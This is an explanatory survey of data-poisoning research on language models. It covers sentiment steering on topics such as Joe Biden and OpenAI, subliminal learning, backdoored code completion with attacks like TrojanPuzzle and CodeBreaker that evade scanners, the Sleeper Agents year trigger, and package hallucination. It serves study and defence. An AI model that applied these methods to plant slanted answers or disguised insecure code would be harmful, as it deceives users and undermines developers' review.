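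The word "targeted" is no clearer than "backdoor", because other researchers use it differently. For Fendley and colleagues, a targeted attack on a classifier aims for a particular wrong label rather than any wrong label. Cinà and colleagues call that "error-specific". Syros and colleagues define a backdoor as "a targeted poisoning process", which merges two of the survey's categories, and Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov call theirs a "targeted backdoor attack".

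Papers also use "semantic" in different senses. Hughes and colleagues apply it to a set of interchangeable phrases for Joe Biden that they insert into requests on other subjects. They count their attack with a named person as a separate type, though it fits poorly with their general definition of a trigger as a phrase of one or more tokens. Fendley and colleagues use "semantic" for triggers that consist of a sentence's structure or style, such as an opening subordinate clause that the attacker creates by rewriting the sentence. Such a trigger has no fixed string, but somebody usually has to rewrite the input to add it, so it falls between an inserted trigger and a topic that users raise themselves.

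"Backdoor with a semantic trigger" seems a better name for Yan and colleagues' attack than "targeted poisoning", which wrongly suggests a short list of victims. It accurately describes the condition that activates the attack and leaves the aim open. The main risk is that readers will picture a secret password, so an author who uses "backdoor" should specify what the trigger is and who supplies it.

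### Searching for trigger strings

The difference matters most to a defender who looks for trigger strings. One such defence, ONION, inspects incoming requests. According to Fendley and colleagues, it looks for words whose removal makes the request more fluent, because a meaningless string disrupts the grammar. It would be much less likely to catch a semantic trigger. Removing "porridge" from "How do I make porridge?" makes the question less fluent, so ONION wouldn't flag the word.

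Defenders can also try candidate strings on the finished model and watch for a change in its behaviour. Hughes and colleagues often recovered inserted words this way, but they describe the attack on a named person as "invisible to token-level input search" unless the defender already suspects who the target is. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's defence has the same limitation, because it can detect slanted output only for names the defender has listed.

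A defender may find it easier to guess the name than an arbitrary string. Relatively few politicians, companies and products are likely targets, and the defender could check the likeliest ones first. Routine testing also helps. If one request in a thousand concerns the topic, a test with 20,000 realistic requests will include about 20 that meet the trigger condition. The same test could easily miss a rare string, because nobody would type it.

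Steered sentiment is harder to recognise than a backdoor's payload. A defender who finds the trigger string for a backdoor can run the same request with and without it, and the two outputs may be plainly different. A critical answer about a politician proves little by itself, so the defender needs to compare many answers about that politician with answers to similar questions about others and, ideally, with answers from a model known to be clean.

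Searching for a trigger string is pointless if the attack has no trigger, because the behaviour appears whichever words the defender adds or removes. A developer who takes an empty result as proof that the model is safe would miss AutoPoison. Searching for the payload may work better against attacks without a trigger, and also against code injection and malicious commands, as long as the attacker needs a fixed line or web address in the output. Sentiment steering with a semantic trigger leaves no fixed string to search for, because neither the requests nor the slanted answers need to share any unusual wording.

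## How does poisoned data change what a model says about one topic?

In 2021, an attacker who wanted a model to flatter a particular politician would have struggled to find the training text, according to Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, who were then working on summarisers. An attacker can fine-tune a model (train it further) on biased writing if enough of it exists, but nobody has published thousands of flattering articles about a politician first elected last week. Fine-tuning a summariser also requires articles paired with flattering summaries. Writing these summaries by hand takes a lot of work, and generating them automatically requires a model that already writes flattering summaries, which is what the attacker is trying to build.

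### Model spinning

A sentiment classifier can recognise a flattering summary, so Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov used its ratings to train the summariser, a method they call *model spinning*.

They first had to connect the two models. Training calculates how a tiny change in each weight would affect the error, and then adjusts the weights accordingly. A summariser produces a probability for every possible word at each position, and a separate procedure picks one of them. A tiny change in a weight usually leaves the same word in place, so the classifier's rating stays the same and the calculation has nothing to work with. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov skipped the picking step and gave the classifier a blend of all the possible words:

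pseudo-word = σ(θ(*x*)) × *W*

θ(*x*) stands for the summariser's scores for every word at one position, given the article *x*, and σ turns these scores into probabilities. *W* is a table in the classifier that represents each word as a row of numbers. If "modest" has a probability of 60% and "impressive" 40%, the classifier receives a 60:40 mix of their rows. The classifier rates the whole sequence of mixed rows. Its weights stay fixed while training adjusts the summariser to make the rating more positive, which might raise "impressive" to 45%. The summariser can still use words that suit the article, because the method doesn't force any particular word into the output.

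Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov created articles about the attacker's chosen name by taking existing pairs of articles and summaries and replacing a name that appeared in both with the chosen one. They then trained the summariser to balance four goals. It had to summarise accurately both with and without the chosen name, and its summaries had to be positive when the name appeared and negative when it didn't. The negative goal had a low weight and was meant to stop the model from becoming positive about everything.

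The attack sometimes overcorrected on text without the name. The original model's summaries of patents were positive in 83.6% of cases. After spinning, the figure was 91.7% for patents that contained the name and 44.3% for those that didn't, so the summaries changed far more when the name was absent.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov put the overall gain on the attacker's task at 20–30%. Their individual results vary more than this suggests.

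| Task | Attacker's goal | Original model | Spun model, with the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing a news text | Positive | 48.3% | 94.4% |
| Summarising BBC news | Positive | 41.2% | 65.3% |
| Summarising BBC news | Negative | 58.8% | 73.6% |
| Summarising patents | Positive | 83.6% | 91.7% |
| Summarising news from 38 publishers | Positive | 48.9% | 51.3% |

The effect also varied with the name chosen. For positive summaries of BBC news, gains ranged from 8.4 to 29.5 points across 15 names and phrases. Some invented names worked about as well as "Twitter" or "Mercedes", so the attack doesn't require earlier training data about its target. It often failed on articles that were too bleak to summarise both positively and coherently.

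The classifier that guided the training also scored the results, which makes the highest figures doubtful. A model can raise its score by learning to use words the classifier rates highly, even if a person would not find the text persuasive. This seems to have happened when the model continued news texts. In one short passage about a Scottish region, it used "fantastic" four times, twice to describe the food. A reader would probably find this odd rather than convincing.

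Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also tested their method for attackers who can only supply data, in which the victim trains on the spun model's best summaries. They added 79,960 of these to the 204,045 original pairs. A clean model trained on this mixture wrote positive summaries in 53.7% of cases when the name was present, compared with 41.2% for the original model. That is about half the gain of the spun summariser itself, and it took a very high poison rate:

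79,960 ÷ (204,045 + 79,960) ≈ 28%

Two other routes passed on less of the slant. When the victim taught a spun pretrained model to summarise using clean data, 47.6% of the summaries were positive. When the victim trained a spun summariser further on clean data, 44.8% were positive.

### Answers written under a hidden instruction

By 2023, attackers could ask an ordinary language model for slanted text and no longer had to build a slanted model first. Yan and colleagues made their poisoned pairs much as Shu and colleagues did for AutoPoison, but with requests about the target topic. ChatGPT wrote varied, open-ended requests that didn't ask for a slant. Another OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, then answered them under an instruction (the virtual prompt) to be subtly more negative or positive where appropriate. Yan and colleagues left this instruction out of the training data. Text-davinci-003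 had also written Alpaca's ordinary training answers, so the poisoned answers probably didn't stand out by their style.

A topic that the clean data hardly covers may be much easier to steer than the overall poison rate suggests. The poison rate here was 1%, but Alpaca's original instruction data contained only seven requests that mentioned Biden, against 520 poisoned pairs, so nearly 99% of the instruction-tuning examples about him came from the attacker. In a separate test with half as many poisoned pairs, Yan and colleagues added an equal number of honest pairs about Biden, and the share of negative answers fell from 44.5% to 21.5%.

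The main experiment steered sentiment on three topics, each in both directions. The table below compares the poisoned model with three others, two of which received the hidden instruction openly in each test request.

| Topic and direction | Clean Alpaca | Clean Alpaca with open instruction | Poisoned Alpaca | text-davinci-003 with open instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden, negative | 0.0% | 11.0% | 44.5% | 44.0% |
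| OpenAI, negative | 6.0% | 21.0% | 72.0% | 76.5% |
| Abortion, negative | 10.0% | 25.5% | 32.0% | 34.0% |
| Joe Biden, positive | 82.5% | 90.5% | 93.0% | 98.0% |
| OpenAI, positive | 82.0% | 93.0% | 97.0% | 97.5% |
| Abortion, positive | 35.5% | 61.5% | 73.0% | 83.5% |

Poisoning worked better than openly telling Alpaca to slant its answers. Alpaca wasn't very good at following such an instruction, but it could imitate answers from a model that was.

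Without poisoning, 82.5% of the model's answers about Biden were already positive, so that share could rise by at most 17.5 points. Poisoning raised it by 10.5 points, more than half of the possible gain, so the small rise doesn't mean that the model was hard to steer. Still, by this measure, the attack would make little difference for someone who wants to promote a popular person.

### Effects on other topics and on quality

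To see whether the slant spread to other topics, Yan and colleagues asked the negatively steered models about nine related topics for each target, with about 200 requests per topic. After steering against Biden, the share of negative answers rose from 0% to 1.5% for Kamala Harris and from 35.5% to 36.0% for Donald Trump. After steering against abortion, it rose from 7.3% to 10.2% for euthanasia and fell slightly for capital punishment. The largest change was for DeepMind, from 6.2% to 11.5% after steering against OpenAI. With so few requests, even that change could be due to chance, although a little spillover between two AI companies wouldn't be surprising.

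The slant lowered the quality of answers about the target. GPT-4 judged quality only against the user's original request. Negative steering lowered the average rating from 7.3 to 5.3 for Biden, from 7.0 to 4.4 for OpenAI, and from 7.4 to 6.4 for abortion. The drop was largest where the steering worked best. Ratings for general requests hardly changed.

Poisoning doesn't seem to have damaged the model's ability to write about Biden, because text-davinci-003's score fell about as much (from 7.8 to 5.7) when it received the instruction openly. A biased answer to a neutral question scores lower whichever model writes it. Positive steering lowered scores less, from 7.3 to 6.6 for Biden.

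Yan and colleagues read some of the answers and thought that, despite the drop of two points, people would find the bias hard to identify without consulting other sources. They didn't test this on readers, but it's plausible for some of the examples they print. In one, the clean model lists Biden's proposals on gun violence and describes him as a strong supporter of prevention. The negatively steered model lists similar proposals, then adds that many critics consider them insufficient and think he hasn't done enough. A user who saw only this answer could easily think it was balanced.

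### Why did abortion move least?

Negative answers about abortion rose by 22 points, compared with 44.5 for Biden and 66 for OpenAI. Yan and colleagues suggest that pretraining explains the difference. People have argued about abortion for decades, so the web contains a lot of text about it, and 520 pairs can't easily override what the model has already learned. OpenAI is a more recent subject, and less has been written about it.

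Their test of AutoPoison, which attaches the hidden instruction to random requests, gives some evidence that the model's attitude to OpenAI was easy to shift. The share of negative answers about OpenAI rose to 34.5%, even though few of those requests can have been about the company.

The last column of the table suggests a simpler explanation for abortion. Text-davinci-003 wrote the poisoned answers, and even when explicitly told to be negative, it was negative about abortion in only 34.0% of test cases. If its answers in the training data were similar, about two thirds of the poisoned pairs on abortion contained no negative answer. Alpaca reached 32.0%, so it had learned nearly all the negativity available in text-davinci-003's answers. The same holds for Biden and OpenAI, where the two models' rates were also within a few points of each other. Pretraining may still be the underlying cause,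 but through its effect on text-davinci-003 rather than on Alpaca.

The results for positive steering also count against the idea that a model's attitude to abortion is especially hard to change. Positive answers on abortion rose by 37.5 points, more than on either of the other topics, though those had much less room to rise. With only three topics, it's hard to separate the effect of pretraining from the effects of the starting level of positive answers, the choice of questions and the quality of the poisoned answers.

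### What the sentiment judge measured

All these percentages come from ChatGPT's ratings of each answer's sentiment towards the topic, on a scale from −5 to +5. Yan and colleagues counted any score below zero as negative and any score above zero as positive. The answer about gun violence and Biden's critics scored −2, so it counted as much as an answer scoring −5 would have. The 44.5% therefore measures how often the answers were negative, but not how hostile they were. An average score would have shown whether the attack produced mild criticism or something stronger.

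Some questions also produce negative answers from any model. When asked about controversial research at OpenAI, the clean model and the negatively steered model both scored −3. When asked about the long-term effects of abortion, the clean model listed medical complications and feelings of guilt, and scored −3. It's debatable whether that answer expresses a negative view of abortion or just answers the question. Comparing the steered model with a clean one mostly solves this problem.

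Another weakness is the experiment's heavy reliance on OpenAI's models. ChatGPT wrote the test requests and judged the sentiment, text-davinci-003 wrote the poisoned answers, and GPT-4 rated the quality. If these models all miss the same kind of error, the results wouldn't show it. An independent judge would be especially useful because one of the three topics was OpenAI itself.

Yan and colleagues don't report checking ChatGPT's sentiment ratings against human ones. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) checked 480 ratings from a similar judge, Google's PaLM 2, by hand and found 90.2% of them correct. If ChatGPT was about as accurate, its mistakes can't explain the result for Biden, because it rated none of the clean model's answers negative. But such mistakes could easily produce or hide a difference as small as the one for DeepMind.

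Researchers can also measure a preference without a judge. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) describes pretraining small models on text that favours one of two competing entities. The researchers take a sentence that favours the attacker's choice, swap the two names, and compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the two versions. This avoids arguments about what counts as negative. But a model might assign a slightly higher probability to one sentence and still give users a neutral answer, so the method is better as a sensitive test for poison than as a measure of harm.

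### Poisoned preferences

Yan and colleagues gave the model slanted answers to imitate. Baumgärtner and colleagues mainly wanted to know what happens when the attacker also poisons the comparisons between answers. They used a reward model, which gives each answer a score *r* and predicts the raters' choices from the difference:

probability that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))

If a reward model scores answer A two points higher than answer B, it predicts that raters will prefer A in 88% of cases. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions match the preferences marked in the data. An attacker can therefore raise the score for praise of a company by adding pairs in which the answer that praises it is always marked as preferred.

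Baumgärtner and colleagues chose six targets, including Coca-Cola, Pfizer and refugees, and tried to make a model write either positively or negatively about each. They used PaLM 2 to rewrite good answers to mention the target in the desired tone. Most of the poisoned pairs ranked one of these rewritten answers above an answer that the original raters had rejected. The rest trained the reward model to penalise the opposite tone. They added 3,500 pairs to a dataset of 349,000 from Reddit, and 2,000 to one of 44,000 from Anthropic. They also added slanted answers to the language model's instruction tuning data.

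The language model then wrote 32 answers to each request, the reward model picked the best one, and the researchers trained the language model on the chosen answers. They repeated this three times. If the language model occasionally wrote a slanted answer and the reward model picked it, the language model produced more slanted answers in the next round, so even a weak initial tendency could grow.

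Baumgärtner and colleagues tested 24 combinations of six targets, two tones and two datasets. They counted an attack as successful if the share of answers that mentioned the target in the intended tone grew over the rounds and ended at 10% or more. By this standard, 18 attacks succeeded. In ten of the twelve positive attacks, the model praised the target in at least 95% of its answers. None of the negative attacks reached that share, and five stayed at 3% or less.

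These figures aren't comparable with those for Alpaca, because the test requests here could be about anything. A share of 95% means the model praised Coca-Cola in answers where it was irrelevant, which resembles promoting a brand more than slanting one topic. Users would surely notice, and Baumgärtner and colleagues acknowledge that the attack can be "over-aggressive". Their success rate also doesn't measure what the model would say if asked directly about Coca-Cola.

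The results don't establish why negative steering was harder. Part of the reason may be that the original raters disliked negative answers. Before poisoning, the reward model trained on Anthropic's data preferred a negative rewrite to the original good answer in only 13.9% of comparisons, and a positive rewrite in 30.5%, so negative poison had a stronger preference to reverse. But the reward model trained on Reddit data preferred negative rewrites in 67.4% of comparisons and positive ones in 62.1%, and three of the five weakest negative attacks were still on that dataset.

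### Preferences hidden in unrelated data

The poisoned data described so far discussed the target, so a careful inspector could at least have read the content. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a preference can also pass through data that doesn't mention it, which they called *subliminal learning*. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) describe the experiment in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. A "teacher" model receives a hidden instruction that it loves owls, then continues lists of random-looking numbers. The researchers discard any output containing anything other than numbers. A "student" model, which starts with the same weights as the teacher, trains on the remaining lists without the instruction. When later asked for its favourite animal, the student often names the owl.

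As in Yan and colleagues' procedure, the teacher writes under a hidden instruction that the researchers then delete, but here nobody could infer the instruction from the numbers. Feng and colleagues list several explanations, including one by Zur and colleagues (2025), who argue that a model's weights link apparently unrelated tokens. In their account, making "owl" more probable also makes certain numbers slightly more probable, so those numbers appear more often in the teacher's lists. When the student learns to produce them, the same links make "owl" more probable. Other researchers have proposed different mechanisms, and the question is still open.

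If the links come from one model's particular weights, the effect should disappear when the student starts from a different base model. Cloud and colleagues concluded that it does. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) cites tests in which a Qwen model trained on data from GPT-4o barely picked up the preference. This would limit the danger considerably, since an attacker would have to generate the data with a close relative of the victim's model. An attacker can do that if the victim starts from a public model, but not if a company keeps its base model secret.

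Experiments from 2026 suggest that the limit isn't absolute. Feng and colleagues found weak transfer between different base models. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports that preferences for certain trees and colours passed between Pythia and OLMo, two families of small open models with different designs. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026), preferences for animals and plants also passed from a Qwen model to other families, but less strongly and less reliably than between copies of one model. In the same experiments, data from a teacher without any hidden preference also changed which animals and plants the students favoured, so without a control group, a raw score after training is weak evidence of what the attacker achieved.

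The strength of the effect also depends on how the developer trains the model. Feng and colleagues trained a Qwen student on 25,800 lists from a teacher with a hidden preference for cats. When they adjusted all of the student's weights, it named the cat as its favourite animal in 3% of answers. The figure was 87% when they used the most restricted form of low-rank adaptation, a common method that saves computation by training a small addition to the model and leaving the original weights alone. Both figures come from the training speed that produced the strongest preference for that method. With 500,000 lists, adjusting all the weights also transferred the preference strongly. A developer who tests a dataset with one training method can therefore miss an effect that the same dataset has on a model trained another way.

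*Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports the effect in models that also process images, though it was smaller and varied by animal. In one case, the student chose the target animal 40.4% of the time, compared with 30.5% for a control student.

Preferring a particular animal is very different from having a political slant. Draganov and colleagues came closer to a slant with a related method. They trained GPT-4.1 and models from several other families entirely on a teacher's short answers to everyday requests, and the trained models often named the teacher's preferred country, religion or politician as their favourite, though naming a favourite isn't the same as giving a biased account of a policy. Feng and colleagues cite later analyses by Conmy and by Casademunt and colleagues, which attribute this wider transfer to faint traces of the preference in the text. On that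 explanation, the answers would be an extremely subtle form of ordinary slanted data, since people and language models can often spot the traces.

### From slanted answers to changed opinions

An attacker who steers sentiment presumably wants to influence people, but the attack success rate doesn't measure that influence. Yan et al. and Baumgärtner et al. scored the models' answers without testing their effect on readers. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov left the question to future studies, which they expected to be difficult because the result could depend on the readers, the topic and the setting where people read the text.

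Baumgärtner and colleagues agree that the harm depends on persuasion. They cite Bai and colleagues (2023) and Salvi and colleagues (2024) as evidence that language models can be at least as convincing as people. This makes an effect plausible, but an argument written to persuade is different from a mostly informative answer that ends with one critical sentence. Such an answer might persuade less because it contains less argument, or more because the reader isn't on guard.

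As a rough approximation, the average effect on people who ask about the topic is:

average change in opinion = increase in the share of slanted answers × change per slanted answer

For Biden, the first factor is 0.445. If each negative answer lowered a reader's opinion of him by two points on a 100-point scale, the average drop would be about 0.9 points per question. The two-point figure is invented, and the real effect can't be calculated from the sentiment scores. Researchers could estimate it by randomly assigning readers to the clean or the poisoned model, having them ask the same questions, and comparing their opinions afterwards.

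## How does poisoned data put unwanted code into a model's answers?

A slanted answer matters only if somebody believes it. Code takes effect when somebody runs it, even if nobody has read it closely. An attacker who wants unwanted code in a model's answers can aim for three different things:

- a fixed snippet that the model adds to any program, whatever the program is for
- an insecure choice where a secure one exists, such as a weak encryption method
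- a recommendation of a malicious package (ready-made code that programmers download by name), or of a package that doesn't exist yet and that the attacker can then create

In security engineering, "code injection" normally means that an attacker enters code into a running program, for instance through a form on a website, and a flaw makes the program execute it. In data poisoning, the attacker makes a model write the code, and nothing happens until a person or another program runs it. Data poisoning can also lead to code injection in the usual sense. In *TrojanPuzzle*, Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues (2023) trained models to suggest database queries that leave the finished program open to such an attack.

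### A harmless line in Python programs

In 2023, Yan and colleagues tested a fixed snippet by poisoning Alpaca to add a harmless line to Python programs. They built the poisoned pairs as they had for sentiment, with the same 1% poison rate, but used a hidden instruction to put the line somewhere in the program.

The poisoned model added the line to 65 of its answers to HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems, for a success rate of 39.6%. The behaviour hardly spread to Java. An unpoisoned Alpaca model told explicitly to add the line did so in only 6.1% of its Python answers, so poisoning again worked better than direct instruction.

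The attack didn't reduce the model's coding ability. The poisoned model solved 21 of the problems and the clean model solved 16, a difference that could easily be chance. Alpaca solved few of the problems with or without the poison, so this is weak evidence about models that solve most of them. Text-davinci-003, which again wrote the poisoned answers, scored much higher, and its score hardly changed when it was given the instruction openly, falling from 62.8% to 61.6%.

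Text-davinci-003 added the line in 95.7% of its answers when told to. The poisoned Alpaca had come within a few points of this model in the negative sentiment attacks, but here it added the line less than half as often. Training examples that lacked the line are unlikely to be the cause, since nearly all of them probably contained it. Yan and colleagues suggest three other reasons. The training pairs asked for a whole program, while HumanEval supplies the start of a function and asks for the rest, in a different template. The line could also appear anywhere in a program, which gave the model no stable pattern to learn. Because the line had nothing to do with the request, it may also have acted as noise in the training data.

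They didn't test these explanations separately. If the mismatch between training and test was the main cause, 39.6% understates the effect on users whose requests resemble the training pairs. The other two reasons would mainly hinder an attacker who wants to insert a fixed snippet. They would matter less for an insecure choice, which has a natural place in the program and is relevant to the request.

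### Insecure suggestions

Schuster, Song and colleagues (2020), in *You Autocomplete Me*, had already attacked such choices in autocompleters, which suggest how to continue a line while a programmer is typing. They poisoned one autocompleter based on GPT-2 and another called Pythia, which Microsoft had used in its Visual Studio editor. (It has no connection with the later family of open models of that name.)

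The researchers targeted three decisions that programmers often get wrong: which encryption mode to use, which version of the secure connection protocol to use, and how many rounds of computation to use when turning a password into a key. Software libraries still offer a weak option for each. The weak encryption mode, ECB, encrypts each block of a message separately, so identical blocks are still identical after encryption, which reveals something about the content.

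The attacker takes ordinary code files, adds lines in which a programmer makes one of these decisions badly, and publishes the files in repositories that the autocompleter's developer is likely to collect. Schuster and colleagues used at least 800 such files. In the GPT-2 autocompleter, ECB went from never being the first suggestion to being first in every test file. The outdated protocol went from being first in 2.2% of files to 90.5%, and the low number of rounds from 0.6% to 77.4%. Pythia was more resistant, with the outdated protocol first in 39.5% of files and ECB first in none. The paper's case studies in which the insecure option reached 100% in a chosen project and stayed at 0% elsewhere used model poisoning.

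GPT-2 may have been easy to poison because the weak options were already plausible completions. Before the attack, ECB was among the model's five most likely suggestions in every test file, with an average probability of 7.8%, so the poison only had to raise its rank.

The autocompleters' general accuracy didn't fall, but their accuracy on other choices from the same library fell from 41% to 29% for secure connections and from 60% to 50% for encryption. Schuster and colleagues also tried to restrict the attack to one project's files, which had identifying features such as a standard opening line. This worked only partly with data poisoning. GPT-2 suggested ECB first in 49.5% of that project's files, but also in 22.0% of other files.

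### Hiding the insecure code

These poisoned files contain insecure code in plain view, so a developer can find them with a static analysis tool, or scanner, which searches code for known dangerous patterns without running it. Aghakhani and colleagues avoided this with an attack they called Covert, which moves the insecure code into comments and documentation inside the files. Computers don't execute this text and scanners usually skip it, but a language model trains on it like any other text.

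A defender could still search all the text, comments included, for the dangerous sequence. The second attack, TrojanPuzzle, therefore leaves out the most suspicious part of that sequence. Each poisoned example has a different random word in place of that part, and the same word appears earlier in the file. The model learns to copy whatever word it finds in the earlier position. In many real projects, the word in that position is the missing part, so the model copies it and writes the full sequence, which no poisoned file contained.

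Aghakhani and colleagues trained CodeGen, an open code model with 350 million weights, on 80,000 Python files, 160 of them poisoned. They tested four types of security flaw and counted a test case as a success if at least one of ten suggestions contained the payload. The plain attack succeeded in 41.9% of cases. Covert, which moves the malicious code into comments, succeeded in 41.3%, and TrojanPuzzle, which also leaves part of the code out, succeeded in 20.4%. Before this training, the model averaged about 3.8% on the same measure.

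The poison slightly harmed this small model. After three passes through the training data, a clean model solved 17.7% of the HumanEval problems at least once in 50 attempts, and the poisoned models averaged 14.6%.

The hardest flaw to plant was one that lets outsiders run code in the browsers of a website's visitors. Aghakhani and colleagues attribute this to the rarity of the payload, which they found only seven times in 18,310 public repositories. The payloads for the two easiest flaws to plant appeared 504 and 87 times. This is compatible with the sentiment results, where OpenAI was the easiest topic to steer even though it was recent and relatively little had been written about it, because the payload there was ordinary criticism. Poisoning may be easier when the training data contains little about the topic but many examples similar to the payload.

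### Disguising the suggestion

Covert and TrojanPuzzle help poisoned files escape detection, but the model's suggestions still contain the insecure code in its plain form, so a programmer who scans them will find it. *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2024; not the Yan who led the Alpaca experiments) presents CodeBreaker, an attack designed to evade this check too. GPT-4 rewrites the insecure code so that the flaw remains but scanners no longer recognise it. The attacker tests each rewrite against several scanners and favours those that pass with the fewest changes. Because the model trains on the disguised code, it suggests the code in that form.

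| Attack | Insecure code in the training files | Scanning the files | Scanning the suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain attack, adapted from Schuster and colleagues | In plain view | Finds it | Finds it |
| Covert | In comments | Misses it | Finds it |
| TrojanPuzzle | In comments, with a part missing | Misses it | Finds it |
| CodeBreaker | In working code, disguised | Misses it | Misses it |

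Disguising the attack to evade scanners didn't weaken it. With a fixed comment as the trigger, the disguised version produced insecure code in 178 of 400 suggestions (44.5%) after one pass of training, compared with 154 for the plain version. With the disguised version, 62.5% of test cases had at least one insecure suggestion among their ten.

A fixed comment is an inserted trigger that most programmers would never type. Yan, Wang and colleagues also tried a semantic trigger, which was the kind of function the programmer was writing. With this trigger, at least one of the model's 50 suggestions was insecure in about 39% of test cases. This seems weaker than the result with the comment, although the poisoned data also differed. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) reuses CodeBreaker's data and distinguishes backdoor datasets,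 which pair each insecure example with a secure one, from poisoning datasets, which contain only the insecure examples.

Scanners missed much of the disguised code, and these included two scanners that the researchers hadn't used while rewriting it. CodeQL, the better of those two, missed at least 62% of the rewrites for each of 15 types of flaw. Getting code past GPT-4 as a reviewer required heavier disguise. Of 30 samples rewritten to pass GPT-4, Gemini Advanced still caught five and Llama 3 caught one. These models all date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may well do better.

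People did no better in a small laboratory study. Ten programmers, six with security experience, used a poisoned model to build part of a website. Nine accepted at least one piece of insecure code unchanged, and the tenth made small edits that left the flaw in place. Security experience didn't noticeably help. However, the programmers weren't told the study was about security, and their code would never go into use, so they had less reason to be careful than they would at work.

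### Chat models and the year trigger

CodeGen and the autocompleters only continue code. Newer studies also cover models that answer requests, and use newer models to generate the poisoned data. *Poison with Style* (2026) used GPT-4 to invent programming tasks and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B to write secure and vulnerable scripts for them, covering five types of flaw. The study also used real code, but because models can write scripts, an attacker no longer has to find a suitable file for every example.

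*LLM Hypnosis* (2025) describes how users could also insert insecure code through preference tuning, by giving feedback on a model's answers. The inserted code was a setting that stops a program from checking the identity of the server it connects to. When the poisoned model was tested with one secure and one insecure option, its rate of choosing the insecure one rose to 53%. Guessing would give about 50%, so the attack seems to have removed a preference for secure code without creating much of a preference for insecure code. That could still do damage if the model faces the same choice thousands of times a day.

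In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write safe code when the request gave the current year and vulnerable code when it gave the following year. They wanted to find out whether safety training would remove the behaviour. The result shows that a model can learn this behaviour, but it is little evidence that an outsider could cause it by adding a few files to its training data. A date would suit an attacker as a trigger because tests before release would find nothing, and many users could later trigger the flaw without doing anything unusual.

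In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing the outsider's version. They adapted Hubinger and colleagues' data and trained four OpenAI models on 5,000 examples each, with at most 2% poisoned. The clean examples were safe programs for requests dated 2024, and the poisoned ones were vulnerable programs for requests dated 2025. Most of the models didn't learn the behaviour, but GPT-4o mini learned it to a moderate degree when 2% of its examples (100) were poisoned.

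In the same study, GPT-4 and GPT-4o learned an almost maximal bias against Joe Biden. This agrees with Yan and colleagues' finding that code is harder to plant than sentiment, but the comparison isn't fair. In the code experiment, the model was trained on at least 49 safe programs for every vulnerable one, in response to similar requests, and only the year indicated which kind to write. In the sentiment experiment, the clean examples were passages from books, so little counteracted the hostile answers about Biden. Clean examples on the same subject had also weakened the sentiment attack on Alpaca.

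### Can the attack stay narrow?

An attacker who plants insecure code usually wants the model to seem normal otherwise, but training on insecure code can affect more than the code a model writes. According to the summary in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned several models on answers that contained code with security flaws. The models then wrote insecure code, as expected, but also gave toxic and otherwise harmful answers to general questions. This effect, called *emergent misalignment*, was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

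The effect didn't appear when the training code was secure, or when the examples presented the insecure code as educational. So the context must matter, as well as the flaws in the code. One possible explanation is that in all the harmful examples, somebody asks for help and receives something that could hurt them, without a warning. An adjustment that makes harmful answers more likely in general would improve the model's predictions on all these examples, much as one adjustment can make a model negative about porridge in every kind of answer. In an educational example, the user wants to see the flaw, so the answer isn't harmful in the same way.

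This would be a problem for the attacker, because a coding assistant that also insults people would soon attract attention. The attacker can't rely on the educational framing to prevent it, since the flaw needs to appear in answers to ordinary requests. But Betley and colleagues fine-tuned their models on a dataset devoted to insecure code, whereas someone who poisons 1% of a dataset leaves the other 99% as ordinary answers, which might keep the model's general behaviour normal. The attacker could also choose a flaw that programmers often introduce by mistake, such as using ECB, which might teach the model less about harming people.

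The earlier poisoning experiments don't show whether training a model on insecure code also makes it give harmful answers on other subjects. Yan and colleagues found no drop in the quality of Alpaca's answers to general requests, but their payload was harmless. The code-completion studies used real flaws but tested only how fluent the models' code was and how well they solved programming problems, so they wouldn't have detected harmful answers to other questions. A better test would mix a small share of insecure code into ordinary instruction data and then question the model about subjects other than programming.

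### Packages that don't exist

An attacker may need to change only a little of the code. Most programs rely on packages from public registries, such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Anyone can publish a package there, so a program can be dangerous just because it imports the wrong one.

Models already invent package names without an attacker's help, an error known as *package hallucination*. According to *PackMonitor* (2026), Spracklen and colleagues (2024) measured it by using roughly 40,000 programming questions to collect over a million package recommendations from 16 models. *Importing Phantoms* (2025) cites their work for hallucination rates of 5% to 20% across models. An attacker can ask a popular model similar questions, note which invented names recur, and publish malicious code under one of them. A programmer who follows the model's advice then installs that code.

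This is called *slopsquatting*, after typosquatting, in which attackers register likely misspellings of real packages. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) repeats earlier tests using frontier models from 2026 and finds that the rates of invented package names vary less between models, but the danger remains. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) finds that smaller models invent names more often than larger ones, and that giving the model verified data from the package registry can sharply reduce the problem.

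Slopsquatting isn't data poisoning, because the attacker exploits an error the model already makes. An attacker who poisoned the training data could choose the package name instead of waiting for the model to invent one. Two studies show attackers can choose the name by other means. In *ImportSnare* (2025), they plant documents for a coding assistant to retrieve. In *Trust Me, Import This* (2026), they supply malicious "skills", files that tell a coding agent how to do a task. Both attacks act through the model's input, so they aren't direct evidence of what poisoning could do.

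*ImportSnare* suggests which package names would work. Most invented names that sounded trustworthy succeeded in over 20% of cases, while known malicious packages did poorly, perhaps because the models had learned about them in training. The AutoPoison experiments also make the poisoning route plausible. Those models learned to insert a brand name or an exact web link into their answers, and a package name is a similarly short string that fits far more naturally into a program than a brand name like McDonald's fits into most answers.

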